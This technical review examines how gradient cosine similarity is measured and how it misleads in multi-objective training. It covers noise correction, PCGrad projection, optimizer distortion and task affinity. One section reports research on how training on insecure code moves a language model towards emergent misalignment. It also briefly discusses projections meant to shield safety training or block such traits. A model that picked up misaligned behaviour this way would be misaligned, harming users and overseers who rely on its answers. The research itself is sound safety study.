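Ji asked whether an image generator could train on smaller copies of its images and still get the same gradient direction. The experiment used a 2-billion-parameter model and measured the mismatch as 1 minus the cosine, then subtracted the mismatch from a control that re-encoded the images at full size. When images shrank from 1,024 to 896 pixels a side, the uncorrected mismatch at the highest noise level was 0.100 with 4 noise samples per image, 0.035 with 8 and −0.016 with 16. Most of the apparent mismatch was therefore sampling error. After correction and extrapolation to unlimited samples,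 a mismatch of 0.019 remained. For images shrunk to 512 pixels, the corrected mismatch was 0.304, so the correction did not erase all differences.

Ji also extrapolated the self-cosine of the full-size gradient to unlimited samples and got 1.005, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.994 to 1.016. So all the disagreement between repeated measurements of that gradient came from too few samples.

The correction is less reliable when noise is heavy. Dividing by a self-cosine of 0.1 also multiplies the random error by ten, and if a self-cosine is close to zero or negative, the result is useless. The only remedy is more samples. Ji discarded undefined and extreme values for this reason. The correction leaves a true zero at zero, so it helps distinguish objectives that are really orthogonal from ones that only look orthogonal.

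In *Decoupling Endpoint and Semantic Transition Learning for Zero-Shot Composed Image Retrieval*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a same-objective baseline to look for interference in particular layers. Their system searches for an image using a reference picture and a written change, such as "make it two birds". One objective trains it to match the target image, and another to represent the change. At a fixed checkpoint, they average each objective's gradient over several batches and take the cosine between the two objectives' gradients in every layer. They then split the batches of a single objective into two groups and take the cosine between the groups' gradients. Their interference score is the second cosine minus the first.

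The score peaked in the middle and deep layers across five random seeds. PCGrad, the projection method of Yu and colleagues, lowered the average score but left the peak in place. This is stronger evidence than a low cosine alone, because comparison with the baseline shows that gradients from different objectives conflict more than gradients from different batches of one objective.

However, subtraction does not completely remove the effect of noise. Suppose the true cosine between objectives is 0.3 in two layers. In a layer with little noise, the self-cosine might be 0.9 and the cross-objective cosine 0.27, so subtracting gives a score of 0.63. In a noisy layer, they might be 0.1 and 0.03, which gives 0.07. The score is nine times as high in the less noisy layer, so some of the peak that Liu, Huang and colleagues found could reflect less noisy gradients in those layers. Dividing the cross-objective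 cosine by the self-cosine, as Ji does, gives 0.3 in both cases.

The two groups in the baseline should each contain as many examples as were used to compute each gradient in the main comparison. If a researcher splits one batch in half to get the baseline, each half has twice the noise ratio of the full batch. The baseline is then too low, which makes the objectives look more compatible than they are.

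### Matched data: a first step towards misalignment

Nadaf's main measurement shows that a cosine can be thousands of times larger than chance and still not distinguish harmful data from other data. This is another reason, besides noise, to choose a baseline carefully.

Nadaf asked whether the first step of training on insecure code already points towards emergent misalignment. The test used 195 pairs of answers to questions unrelated to code. Each pair had one misaligned and one aligned answer of similar length. The misalignment margin is the model's log-probability for the misaligned answer minus its log-probability for the aligned one. Nadaf computed the direction of Adam's first step on a set of training data, using only the signs of the training gradient, and took the cosine between that direction and the gradient of the margin. A positive cosine means that a short enough step makes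 the misaligned answers more likely relative to the aligned ones.

| Data for the first step | Cosine with the misalignment margin |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, answers no longer matched to prompts | 0.0316 |
| Benign chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| The same code, framed as educational | 0.0178 |
| None (random direction) | 0.0000029 |

The cosine for insecure code was more than 6,000 times as large as the cosine for the random direction. But harmless chat had a higher cosine than insecure code, and so did the scrambled version of the code, which kept the same tokens but broke the link between each request and its answer. Every direction that came from real text had a positive cosine with the margin. A researcher who had measured only insecure code and a random direction would have correctly concluded that insecure code points towards misalignment, but would probably also have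 wrongly concluded that this sets it apart from ordinary data.

Nadaf doesn't establish why all real text has this effect. One simple explanation is that any fine-tuning weakens the model's preference for its own style of aligned answer, but in the one case Nadaf could check, the aligned answers became more likely.

In a positive control, a step that trained directly on the misaligned answers from the test had a cosine of only 0.073 with the margin. A cosine of 0.02 in this model is therefore more than a quarter of the value for data designed to produce the effect.

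The closest comparison is with the educational code, which is the same vulnerable code requested as material for a security course. Earlier work had found that this framing largely prevents broad misalignment. For each of 75 groups of related test questions, Nadaf subtracted the educational cosine from the insecure one. The average difference was 0.00142, about 7 per cent of the shared level, and the difference was positive in 69 per cent of the groups. Nadaf tested this result by repeatedly flipping the signs of the differences at random. The p-value was about 1 in 10,000, the smallest the test could give.

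Pairing made such a small difference detectable. Some questions have a much higher cosine than others whatever the training data, and the two sets of readings had a correlation of 0.99 across groups. Subtracting within each group removes that shared variation. The difference was about half a standard deviation when measured against the remaining variation, compared with only 0.08 standard deviations without pairing.

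The result supports only the conclusion that, with the code held constant, presenting it as an ordinary answer instead of teaching material turns the first training step slightly further towards misalignment. The difference did not show up in this model's behaviour. After 375 steps, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for those trained on educational code.

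The first-step readings predicted how far the margin would move on each group of questions, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80. But readings from one dataset predicted the results of training on the other nearly as well, so they mostly reflected which questions were easy to shift.

Nadaf also studied three models that other researchers had already made broadly misaligned, measuring the cosine between each model's total weight change and the margin's gradient at the original model. The values were between 0.0028 and 0.0037, five to seven times lower than for the first step on insecure code and lower than for benign chat. These models learned from medical, financial and sports advice, so the comparison mixes different subjects. The results still show that a weight change can produce misalignment while having a very small cosine with the margin's starting gradient. Nadaf used separate projection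 experiments to test what causes the misalignment.

Measuring a cosine this small also requires careful arithmetic. The inner product here adds about 10 billion terms, most of which cancel. Nadaf warns that the reduced-precision numbers common in training would introduce errors larger than the signal. Nadaf therefore computed the gradients in single precision and summed the products in double precision.

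### How small effects add up

The effect of a cosine as small as 0.005 can add up because training takes thousands of steps. Suppose the gradients keep a constant length and the cosine between A and B averages 0.005, with a standard deviation of 0.02. About 40 per cent of the readings will be negative. Over 1,000 steps the cosines add up to about 5, give or take 0.6 if the readings vary independently from step to step. To first order, those steps lower B's loss as much as five steps of the same length taken directly against B's gradient. The average over many steps, with its uncertainty, is therefore more informative than any one reading.

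*How to guess a gradient* shows that training can succeed with very poor alignment. When the experiments replaced the true gradient with a guess, a cosine of about 0.02 between the two was enough to reach high training accuracy on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small images. The paper also compared a biased and an unbiased guess with the same cosine to the true gradient, and found that bias was the main obstacle. Errors that point the same way at every step move the parameters steadily off course, whereas errors that vary from step to step largely cancel.

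If the gradients of objectives A and B are orthogonal, any harm to B from a step on A comes from curvature. When the steps keep going in one direction, the curvature term grows with the square of the number of steps. If one step raises B's loss by 0.00001, a hundred such steps would raise it by about 0.1, assuming the curvature stays constant.

During such a run, the same upward curvature would turn the cosine from zero to negative after the first step. A researcher who kept measuring along the run could see the conflict appear, but could miss it by measuring only at the start or in a different run.

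### Near-zero cosine and a large drop in performance

Ding and colleagues give the most detailed example of damage that a whole-model cosine did not reveal. Their Qwen model's mathematics score fell from 66.49 to 57.66 over the question-answering and creative-writing stages. Most of the drop came during question answering, even though the cosine between mathematics and question answering was near zero. The coding and question-answering scores changed little once the model had trained on those subjects.

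In the joint run where Ding and colleagues measured the cosine, the model scored 64.80 on mathematics, not far below the 66.84 of a model trained on mathematics alone. The near-zero cosine was therefore a fair guide to that run, but a poor one to the sequential run, where question answering was trained without mathematics batches to pull the parameters back. They also compared the cosine with zero rather than with a same-subject baseline. Reinforcement-learning gradients are noisy, and the noise may have hidden some real agreement or conflict.

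When Ding and colleagues separated the gradients by attention and MLP module (an MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token on its own), some modules showed consistent conflict between the two subjects and others showed consistent alignment. The values were still small, and they treat the pattern only as a hint. Where conflict in one module cancels alignment in another, the first-order harm and benefit of a plain gradient step also cancel. In that case, local conflict can explain a loss of performance only if something upsets the balance, such as curvature or an optimizer like Adam, which rescales the modules differently.

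The changes to the weights were more informative. In models trained on one subject, between 77 and 89 per cent of parameters barely changed. Ding and colleagues took the 10 per cent of MLP neurons in each layer that changed most for each subject. For each pair of subjects, they measured overlap as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was below 0.19 for every pair. By contrast, the overlap between the neurons most active on mathematics and those most active on question answering was 0.515. Training on these two subjects mostly changed different neurons, but the model used many of the same neurons for both. Among the neurons that both subjects changed strongly, the changes pointed in opposing directions in layers 3 to 6 and in similar directions in layers 14 to 21.

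Ding and colleagues used these measurements to select the parts of the question-answering update most likely to have damaged mathematics performance. They scored MLP neurons by how active each neuron was in both subjects, how much question-answering training had changed it, and how far that change opposed the earlier mathematics training. They then reset the selected weights to their values before the question-answering stage, without further training.

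Resetting 1.3 per cent of the units raised the mathematics score from 59.90 to 61.25, recovering 20.4 per cent of the drop. Resetting the same number of random units lowered the score to 59.49. Resetting a larger selection of 9.8 per cent, which included attention weights, raised the score to 63.68 and recovered 57.4 per cent of the drop, while the question-answering score fell by only 0.13 points. This is better evidence than any of the cosines, because the researchers changed the weights and measured the effect.

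It is less clear that opposing directions identify the harmful weights. Leaving direction out of the score cut the recovery to 9.6 per cent, but ranking neurons by shared activity alone recovered the full 20.4 per cent if each layer kept the same number of neurons as under the complete score. The choice of layers may therefore matter more than the choice of neurons within them. All the results come from single training runs, and the gain in the smaller test was only 1.35 points.

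The high curvature along the larger selected change at the end of the mathematics stage partly fits the same explanation. This curvature was 4.5 times that along a random change with the same number of units in every layer and module, and 7.4 times that along a random change that matched only the total numbers. With a smaller probe step, the ratios were 4.0 and 5.1. But 150 steps into the question-answering stage, the ratios had fallen to 1.3 and 2.2, and at the checkpoint that ended the stage, the curvature along the selected change was negative. The damage depends on the average curvature over the whole path between the two checkpoints, which Ding and colleagues did not measure.

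The damage was easy to repair with 135 more steps of mathematics training at the end, which raised the mathematics score from 57.66 to 66.04 and changed the other three subjects' scores by less than a point each. The amount of damage also varied between models. In a Phi-4-mini model, training on question answering lowered the mathematics score only from 48.14 to 47.56.

The order of training mattered too. When the Qwen model learned question answering first and mathematics second, its question-answering score fell only from 63.31 to 63.00. At any given point in training, the cosine between the two tasks' gradients is the same whichever task comes first, so one reading taken before either stage could not have predicted which order would harm performance.

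## What do readings before and after a projection prove?

Some researchers change one gradient so that its cosine with another becomes zero, train on the changed version, and log the cosine before and after the change. The second reading is nearly always close to zero because the projection formula guarantees it. This reading confirms that the code works, but only other measurements can show what happened to the objectives, including whether one still affects the other.

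### The projection formula and PCGrad

Projecting a gradient g away from a vector t means subtracting g's component along t:

g′ = g − (g · t / ‖t‖²) t

Suppose a model trains with gradient g = (3, 1), and a researcher suspects this training also teaches a trait, a learned behaviour with its own loss. The gradient of the trait loss is t = (1, 2). The inner product of g and t is 3 + 2 = 5 and their lengths are √10 and √5, so their cosine similarity is 5/√50, or about 0.71. The projection removes the component of g along t, which is (5/‖t‖²)t = (5/5)t = t, and leaves g′ = g − t = (2, −1).

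PCGrad, the method of Yu and colleagues, applies this formula to gradients that conflict. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of every task's loss at the current parameters.
2. For each task, copy its gradient and go through the other tasks in random order.
3. If the copy has a negative inner product with another task's original gradient, subtract the copy's component along that gradient. Otherwise leave the copy alone.
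4. Add up the finished copies and pass the sum to the optimizer in place of the ordinary gradient.

For the conflicting gradients used earlier, (3, 4) for objective A and (5, −12) for objective B, the projected gradients are about (3.98, 1.66) and (8.96, −6.72). At a learning rate of 0.001, the PCGrad step lowers B's loss by 0.125 and A's by 0.019 to first order, whereas the plain joint step raised A's by 0.008. If two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, both projected gradients are zero and training stops, though Yu and colleagues think this is unlikely with noisy batches.

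With two tasks, a short enough plain gradient step along the PCGrad direction raises neither loss. This is not guaranteed with more tasks, as *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* points out. Suppose tasks A, B and C have gradients (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, −1). Projecting A's gradient away from B's gives (0.5, 0.5), which conflicts with C's. Projecting the result away from C's gives (0.5, 0), whose cosine with B's gradient is −0.71, the same as for A's original gradient.

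Yi and colleagues use the formula to protect a model's safety training from a user's fine-tuning data. When the two gradients conflict, they project the user's gradient away from the safety gradient and then add the safety gradient. They describe the projected gradient as the part of the user's task that does not interfere with safety. That description is true to first order, for a plain gradient step, on the safety examples in that batch. Their experiments used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, so it may not hold for the steps the model took.

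### Projecting to block a trait

The same formula can remove agreement. Kitkana and Arora reversed PCGrad's condition in their digit experiment, where a student network learns its teacher's skill at reading digits from outputs that have nothing to do with digits. They projected the training gradient away from the trait gradient only when the inner product was positive, aiming to block the trait while letting training continue.

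Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, block traits such as emergent misalignment without computing a trait gradient. They fine-tune a model once in the ordinary way and find the strongest single direction of change in each adapted weight matrix. They then discard that model, start again, and remove the gradient's component along those fixed directions at every step, whatever its sign. A zero reading in such a run shows only that the projected gradient has no component along the fixed directions. The projected gradient could still have a positive cosine similarity with the gradient of a loss that measures misalignment directly.

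### Why the reading afterwards is zero

Taking the inner product of g′ with t gives

g′ · t = g · t − (g · t / ‖t‖²) ‖t‖² = 0

This holds for any two vectors as long as t is not zero, even if t is the gradient of an irrelevant loss or a list of random numbers. The check is worth having because a reading well away from zero would reveal a bug, such as projecting one set of layers and measuring another, but a reading of zero doesn't show whether the intervention worked.

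The projection also guarantees a cosine of zero only with the vector it used. In the example, suppose a fresh batch of trait data has the gradient (2, 1). Its inner product with g′ = (2, −1) is 3 and both lengths are √5, so the cosine is 0.6. A plain gradient step using g′ would still lower the trait loss on that batch.

When gradients are noisy, most of the alignment can survive in this way. With r again as the noise ratio, noise unrelated to g makes ‖t‖² about 1 + r times as large without changing the average inner product. Projecting at every step therefore removes only about 1/(1 + r) of the inner product with the true trait gradient. When r is 9, about nine-tenths of the true alignment remains, even though the logged value is zero.

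One-sided rules, which project only when the inner product has a chosen sign, also introduce a bias. If a run removes only positive components, its positive readings become zero and its negative ones don't change, so the average afterwards is zero or slightly negative. Under PCGrad, which removes only negative components, the average for a pair of tasks is zero or slightly positive.

This small remainder can matter. Suppose half of the readings are 0.03 and half are −0.02, so the average is 0.005. After a one-sided projection removes the positive components, the average is −0.01. If the gradients keep the same length, plain gradient steps now push away from the trait twice as hard as they pushed towards it before the projection. If the trait fails to appear in such a run, the reason may be this push away from it rather than the removal of its source.

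### What the optimizer does to the zero

Researchers usually project the gradient and then pass it to an optimizer such as Adam. Early in training, Adam's update is close to the sign of the gradient, as *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) notes. The projected gradient g′ = (2, −1) is orthogonal to the trait loss's gradient, (1, 2), but a sign step changes the parameters by (−η, +η), which raises the trait loss by −η + 2η = η.

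| Reading in the worked example | Trait batch used for the projection, (1, 2) | Fresh trait batch, (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine before projection | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Cosine after projection | 0 | 0.6 |
| Trait loss change, plain step along g′ | 0 | −3η |
| Trait loss change, sign step along g′ | +η | −η |

The same sign step raises the trait loss on one batch and lowers it on the other, but a reader couldn't learn either fact from a log that recorded only the zero cosine after projection.

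*Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) measures how often this happens in networks that learn to solve physics equations. These networks have separate losses for the equation itself and for its boundary and initial conditions. The experiments use ConFIG, a method that constructs a direction in conflict with none of the losses, and then check the step that the optimizer produces from it. These are the results for Burgers' equation with three losses:

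| Optimizer | Steps where the raw gradients conflict | Steps where the constructed direction conflicts with a loss | Steps where the update conflicts with a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 99.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 100.0% | 0% | 86.3% |
| RMSProp | 87.1% | 0% | 24.7% |
| Adam | 73.7% | 0% | 57.4% |

Across three equations, each with two or three losses, Adam's update conflicted with at least one loss on 12.8 to 64.6 per cent of steps. The middle column is zero throughout, which would look like complete success in a training log. Every conflict in the last column therefore comes from the optimizer.

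The problem was much rarer in a language model. In *UP-MOPD*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate a medical teacher and a general one at the same time, using AdamW. On 1,391 steps that included both kinds of data, they checked whether the combined gradient, and then the actual update, would raise either loss to first order. The two checks disagreed on 9.99 per cent of steps. The gradient looked safe but the update was harmful on 1.65 per cent of steps. In the remaining disagreements, 8.34 per cent of steps, a gradient that looked harmful led to a safe update, so a projection before the optimizer would have intervened unnecessarily.

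However, these were ordinary combined gradients, and many of them probably lay well inside the safe region. A projected gradient lies exactly on that region's edge, at 90 degrees to the vector just removed, so even a slight distortion can move it to either side. The rate for projected gradients could therefore be higher than 1.65 per cent.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a direct measure of this leakage. The paper trains models to stop refusing harmless requests and projects the training gradient away from a set of directions associated with refusal. It then applies AdamW's rescaling to the projected gradient and computes the share of the resulting vector's length that lies along those directions. It does the same with the unprojected gradient for comparison.

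In the worked example, with t as the only protected direction, the rescaling that produces the sign step turns (2, −1) into (1, −1). The leakage is then 0.32, compared with 0.87 for (3, 1) under the same rescaling, so the projection has removed much of the component but not all of it. The remaining component now works against the trait, which can't be seen from the leakage because leakage has no sign.

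*Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* offers a simple correction that zeroes any entry of the update whose sign disagrees with the conflict-free direction, then enlarges the rest. It would not change the update in the worked example, because (1, −1) and (2, −1) already agree in every sign. The correction guarantees that the update does not oppose the conflict-free direction, but the update may still conflict with an individual loss.

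Projecting the update itself, as Zhu and colleagues do for updates that would raise a loss, removes the optimizer's distortion. In the example, (−η, +η) becomes (−1.2η, +0.6η), which has no first-order effect on the trait batch with gradient (1, 2). On the fresh batch, however, the trait loss falls by 1.8η, more than it did before the projection. The error that comes from using a single batch remains.

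### What the reading before projection shows

The reading before projection is more informative because the formula does not determine it. It shows whether there was anything to remove. The 2026 study *Orthogonal Gradient Constraints Shape Noisy-Label Memorization Dynamics* removes the part of each gradient that is parallel to the weights, which would otherwise make the weights grow or shrink. In one setting the cosine before projection was noticeably negative, so the projection was removing a real component. The study also measured an effect on the model. The weight vector, whose length that component would have changed, stayed shorter than under Adam alone.

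In a run that uses projection to block a trait, a positive cosine before each projection shows that the training data still pull the model towards the trait. Kitkana and Arora reported a small positive cosine before projection and one near zero after it, and took this as a sign that the intervention was actively cancelling the aligned component. This fairly describes what the code did to the gradient, but the readings don't measure the pull in the control run, which is identical except that it has no projection. The two runs separate after the first step, so every later reading comes from parameters that the control run never reaches.

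The comparison can be misleading, as a small example shows. Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, which both start at 1. The training loss is ½x² + ½y², the trait loss is ½x², and the learning rate is 0.1. In the control run, both parameters shrink by a tenth at each step. The cosine stays at 0.71, but the inner product falls from 1 to 0.12 over ten steps as the trait loss approaches its minimum.

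With projection, x never moves, so the inner product before projection stays at 1, while the cosine rises from 0.71 to 0.94 as y shrinks. Adding up the blocked first-order effects over ten steps gives an estimate that projection prevented a fall of 1.0 in the trait loss. That is twice the initial trait loss of 0.5 and more than the fall of 0.44 in the control run. The estimate is too large because x stays fixed, so the same first-order effect is added at every step.

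### How little a projection removes

In the worked example, the projection shortens the gradient by 29 per cent, from √10 to √5. At the cosines usual in large networks, it shortens the gradient far less. The removed component is cos φ times as long as the original gradient, and the remainder is √(1 − cos² φ) times as long. At a cosine of 0.0075, the removed component is 0.75 per cent as long as the original gradient, but the projection shortens the gradient by only about 0.003 per cent.

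Kitkana and Arora show that, for a plain gradient step, projection multiplies first-order progress on the training loss by sin² φ. At a cosine of 0.0075, projection reduces that progress by about 0.006 per cent, so the training loss should follow almost the same curve with or without it. Neither the gradient's length nor the training loss can therefore show whether the intervention affected the trait. A small removed component can still matter, because small effects add up over a run.

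### Conflict comes back at the next step

Projection changes the update but not the losses, so the conflict can return at the next step. In *Recon*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) tested how much it returns. They trained image models on several tasks at once, computed the cosine between every pair of task gradients at every iteration, and counted the severe conflicts, which they defined as cosines below −0.01, −0.02 or −0.04, depending on the dataset. They compared ordinary joint training with PCGrad and three other methods that alter or reweight the task gradients.

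| Change in severe conflicts compared with joint training | Multi-Fashion+MNIST | CityScapes | NYUv2 | PASCAL-Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCGrad | −3.74% | +0.89% | −3.37% | −0.86% |
| GradDrop | −7.01% | +1.72% | −3.34% | +0.24% |
| CAGrad | +0.08% | −7.36% | +1.93% | −0.07% |
| MGDA | −7.80% | −22.11% | +7.95% | +6.98% |

PCGrad barely changed the number of later conflicts, and on CityScapes there were slightly more. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Only one entry in the table is a reduction of more than a tenth, and that entry's method increased conflict on two other datasets.

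Shi and colleagues conclude that gradient surgery cannot effectively reduce conflict, and suggest that conflict arises from the tasks and how they share parameters. The evidence supports this, but it does not show that surgery is useless. PCGrad removes the opposing components from each step, which could help a model learn even if the same conflict reappeared every time. These counts don't measure performance, so they can't show whether it does help.

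The Recon method finds the shared layers where conflict is most frequent, gives each task a separate copy of them, and trains again from scratch. Added to joint training, it reduced severe conflicts by 57 to 84 per cent. Part of this reduction comes from the way conflicts are counted, since the cosine covers only the parameters that remain shared, and these no longer include the layers with the most frequent conflict. On PASCAL-Context, separating the same number of randomly chosen layers reduced severe conflicts by 46 per cent, not far short of Recon's 57. On the other three datasets it increased them by 25 to 53 per cent, so the choice of layers mattered there.

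### Is zero the right target?

In *Gradient Vaccine*, Wang, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2020) noted that the cosine is always zero after PCGrad's projection. They argued that PCGrad implicitly assumes zero is the right target for every pair of tasks. They trained translation models on 25 languages paired with English and found that related languages had more similar gradients. For example, the gradients for translating into French were more similar to those for Spanish than to those for Hindi. Many pairs had positive cosines throughout training, so PCGrad never acted on them, even when the cosine was low for that pair.

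Their method keeps a running average of the cosine for each pair of tasks, separately for each group of parameters, and uses it as the target. When the current cosine falls below the target, the method adds enough of one task's gradient to the other's to reach the target. For the orthogonal vectors (2, −1) and (1, 2), a target of 0.6 means adding 0.75 times the second vector to the first, which gives (2.75, 0.5) and a cosine of exactly 0.6. With a target of zero, the formula reduces to PCGrad's projection.

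The reading after this procedure is therefore as uninformative as the zero after PCGrad. A log could show good agreement between two tasks, with a cosine similarity of 0.6, just because the training code used 0.6 as its target.

The choice of target also matters when blocking a trait. Nadaf found that the first training steps on harmless chat and on insecure code both had a positive cosine with a measure of misalignment. Projecting the insecure-code gradient to a cosine of zero would remove this common component as well as anything specific to the code. The resulting run would push towards misalignment less than ordinary chat does, so blocking the trait would not show that the code had contributed anything unusual. To isolate the code's own contribution, a researcher would need to reduce the cosine only to the level of comparable harmless data.

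### Readings worth logging

A useful log includes the cosine between the projected gradient and a trait gradient from a fresh batch not used in the projection. If the cosine with the fresh trait gradient is 0.6 both before and after projection, the projection has mostly removed noise. The self-comparison described earlier helps show whether a low cosine is only noise.

The log should also include the inner product of that fresh gradient with the actual update. After projecting the update, Zhu and colleagues check the inner products again after rounding, because rounding can undo the correction. They point out that this check guarantees only that no loss on the current batch rises to first order, so curvature can still raise a loss.

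The measured change in the trait loss on held-out examples includes the effect of curvature. It helps to take the step twice from the same saved state, once with the projection and once without. *Gradient-Update Mismatch* makes this kind of comparison for its correction, which projects the update after the optimizer produces it. Both updates use the same parameters, optimizer state, batch and learning rate, and the score is the largest relative rise in any of the losses. The corrected update did better in 95.1 per cent of comparisons.

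Projection can also shorten a step, and a shorter step might do less harm regardless of its direction. The paper therefore tests a third version, the original update scaled to the length of the corrected one. The corrected update still did better than this scaled one in 93.4 per cent of cases, so most of the benefit came from its direction.

When the projection removes only 0.75 per cent of the gradient, one step may change the trait loss too little to measure. Training with and without the projection for a few hundred steps, from the same saved state and with the same batches in the same order, gives the difference time to grow.

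## Does gradient conflict predict how well a model learns each objective?

The cosine describes a single training step, but many researchers log it hoping to predict the outcome of a whole run. They can measure that outcome in several ways. Training loss measures how well the model fits its training data. Performance on new data measures how well the model learned the task, and researchers usually compare this with the performance of a model trained on that task alone. They call the difference transfer, which is negative when joint training does worse. When training moves from one objective to another, they can also measure forgetting, the loss of a skill the model learned earlier.

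A measure that predicts training loss may not predict performance on new data well. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, trained a network to recognise clothing from 25,000 images. Adding a second task with another 25,000 clothing images improved its accuracy on new images, whereas adding the same images with shuffled labels reduced it. Both differences appeared when they compared the networks at equal training loss, while that loss was still more than a thousand times its final value. The cosine is computed from the gradients of losses on training batches, so we should expect it to track optimization better than it tracks accuracy on new data.

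### Early gains from removing conflict

In 2020, the main evidence that conflict matters was the gains Yu and colleagues reported for PCGrad. On Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, one network trained with PCGrad solved every task in a set of 10 and about 70 per cent of the tasks in a set of 50. A network trained in the ordinary way learned less than half of either set. Separate networks for each task eventually matched PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples on the small set and 15 million more on the large one.

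PCGrad changes both the length and the direction of the gradient, so Yu and colleagues also tested each change alone. Changing only the length did much worse than the full method, which suggests that direction mattered. But these experiments tested a fix for conflict, and they didn't show that runs with more conflict end up worse. PCGrad may also work for reasons other than the one its inventors had in mind.

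### Forgetting in a network of resistors

In *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks*, Ibrahim (2026) directly varied the conflict between tasks learned by a simulated electrical circuit. Two input nodes have fixed voltages, the voltage at a third node is the prediction, and training adjusts how well each connection conducts. Task A requires an output of 1 for the inputs (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 1). The next task requires α and 1 − α for the same inputs, so it repeats task A when α is 1 and reverses it when α is 0.

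The gradients had a cosine of 1 when the tasks were identical and −1 when they were opposite. There was no forgetting with identical tasks and the most with opposite tasks, where the loss on task A rose from 0.081 to 0.494 in a typical run. Ibrahim then trained 10 circuits on task A followed by a range of other tasks, including 20 random ones per circuit. The initial cosine had a correlation of −0.69 with forgetting and accounted for a little under half of the variation. A much simpler quantity, the difference between the two outputs that the new task requires, had a correlation of −0.935 and accounted for 87 per cent.

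The cosine did worse because the circuit can learn only one number on these tasks. Its output voltage is a weighted average of the two input voltages, so if the output is p for the inputs (1, 0), it must be 1 − p for (0, 1). Every task's gradient is therefore a multiple of the gradient of p, and the cosine between two tasks is always 1 or −1, or undefined if a gradient is zero.

Ibrahim's figures fit this account. A final loss of 0.088 on the reversed task implies that p is √0.088, or 0.297, which gives the reported loss of (1 − 0.297)² = 0.494 on task A. The cosine shows whether the new task moves p in the same direction as task A does, but not how far. A correlation of −0.69 is quite good for what is effectively a yes-or-no measure. But this circuit is very different from a large network, where gradients can be orthogonal and usually nearly are. Ibrahim calls the measure a "local diagnostic"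 of conflict, not a complete theory of forgetting.

### Predicting the benefit of joint training on molecules

The most direct evidence for prediction comes from Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*. They used Tox21, a collection of 12 toxicity tests on about 7,800 chemical compounds, which gives 66 pairs of tasks. For each pair, they trained a separate model on each task and a joint model on both, with three random seeds for each. They defined the benefit of joint training as the joint model's AUC minus the average AUC of the separate models. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

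The correlation between the pairs' gradient cosines and the benefit was 0.71. Pairs with a cosine above 0.05 gained 2.3 per cent on average, and pairs below 0.02 lost 1.8 per cent. However, 31 per cent of the low-cosine pairs still benefited, and 22 per cent of the high-cosine pairs did not.

This tests prediction because Zhang and Cheng measured the outcome separately for each pair. The reported p-value, below one in 100 million, overstates the certainty of the result. Each task appears in 11 of the 66 pairs, so one task that trains badly with every other task can affect a sixth of the data. All the pairs also come from one collection of compounds.

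Grouping tasks by gradient similarity also beat grouping them at random. With four groups, the average AUC was 78.3 per cent, compared with 74.1 per cent for random groups. But random grouping is a weak baseline. A chemist could also group the tests by how closely their results correlate, which requires no training. Ibrahim's experiment shows that such a simple description of the tasks can predict better than the cosine.

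### Do the tasks have to share training examples?

Zhang and Cheng claim that gradient cosines reveal relationships between tasks only if the tasks share training examples. They measure overlap as the number of compounds tested for both tasks divided by the number tested for at least one. They argue that the cosine is close to useless below about 30 per cent overlap, and they recommend at least 40 per cent. They think this explains seven years of inconsistent results in multi-task learning, because common chemistry benchmarks have far less overlap than that.

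The claim rests on a sound idea. As the formula for a single layer showed, a gradient cosine depends on how similar the inputs are as well as on the losses. When both tasks use the same compounds, differences between the inputs can't be mistaken for differences between the tasks.

The evidence for a threshold is weaker. Zhang and Cheng randomly reduced the overlap between tasks and checked how well the gradient cosines matched the correlations between the tasks' labels. The match fell from 0.79 at full overlap to 0.53 at 40 per cent and 0.25 at 30 per cent. But they could compute the label correlations only from compounds the tasks shared, so the correlations also became less reliable as the overlap shrank. They estimate that this caused half of the decline. The experiment also measured agreement with label correlations rather than the benefit of joint training, so it doesn't show how much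 overlap is needed to predict that benefit.

The data are also somewhat unclear. Zhang and Cheng describe this as an experiment on a drug side-effect dataset with 351 task pairs and a match of 0.94 at full overlap, but their detailed results cover only 66 pairs and start at 0.79.

Their results on kinases, a family of enzymes that many drugs target, are hard to reconcile with a strict threshold. The average overlap between these tasks was about 20 per cent, yet the match between gradient cosines and label correlations was 0.67, slightly better than the 0.65 on Tox21 with full overlap. Zhang and Cheng attribute the match to the pairs with high overlap, since overlap varied from 5 to 60 per cent. They cite a match of 0.92 among four closely related kinases with about 50 per cent overlap, but four kinases make up only 6 of the 210 pairs. A better test would use only pairs with less than 30 per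 cent overlap, where they would expect almost no match.

They also offer an invalid proof that the cosine carries no information when tasks share no examples. It assumes that gradients from separate examples are independent once the parameters are fixed, and wrongly concludes that their cosine can't depend on how the tasks are related. Two identical tasks with separate examples from the same source are like two batches of one objective, whose gradients have a positive cosine on average. If the true gradients were orthogonal instead, the cosine would average about zero, so it can distinguish these cases even when the tasks share no examples.

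Shared examples therefore help but are not necessary. Zhang and Cheng caution that their threshold may not carry over to other fields, and that even high alignment does not guarantee a benefit from joint training.

### Counting conflicts

In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) counted how many pairs of task gradients had a negative cosine similarity in each epoch, or pass through the data. They used several image datasets and models of different widths and depths, all trained on the unweighted average of the task losses.

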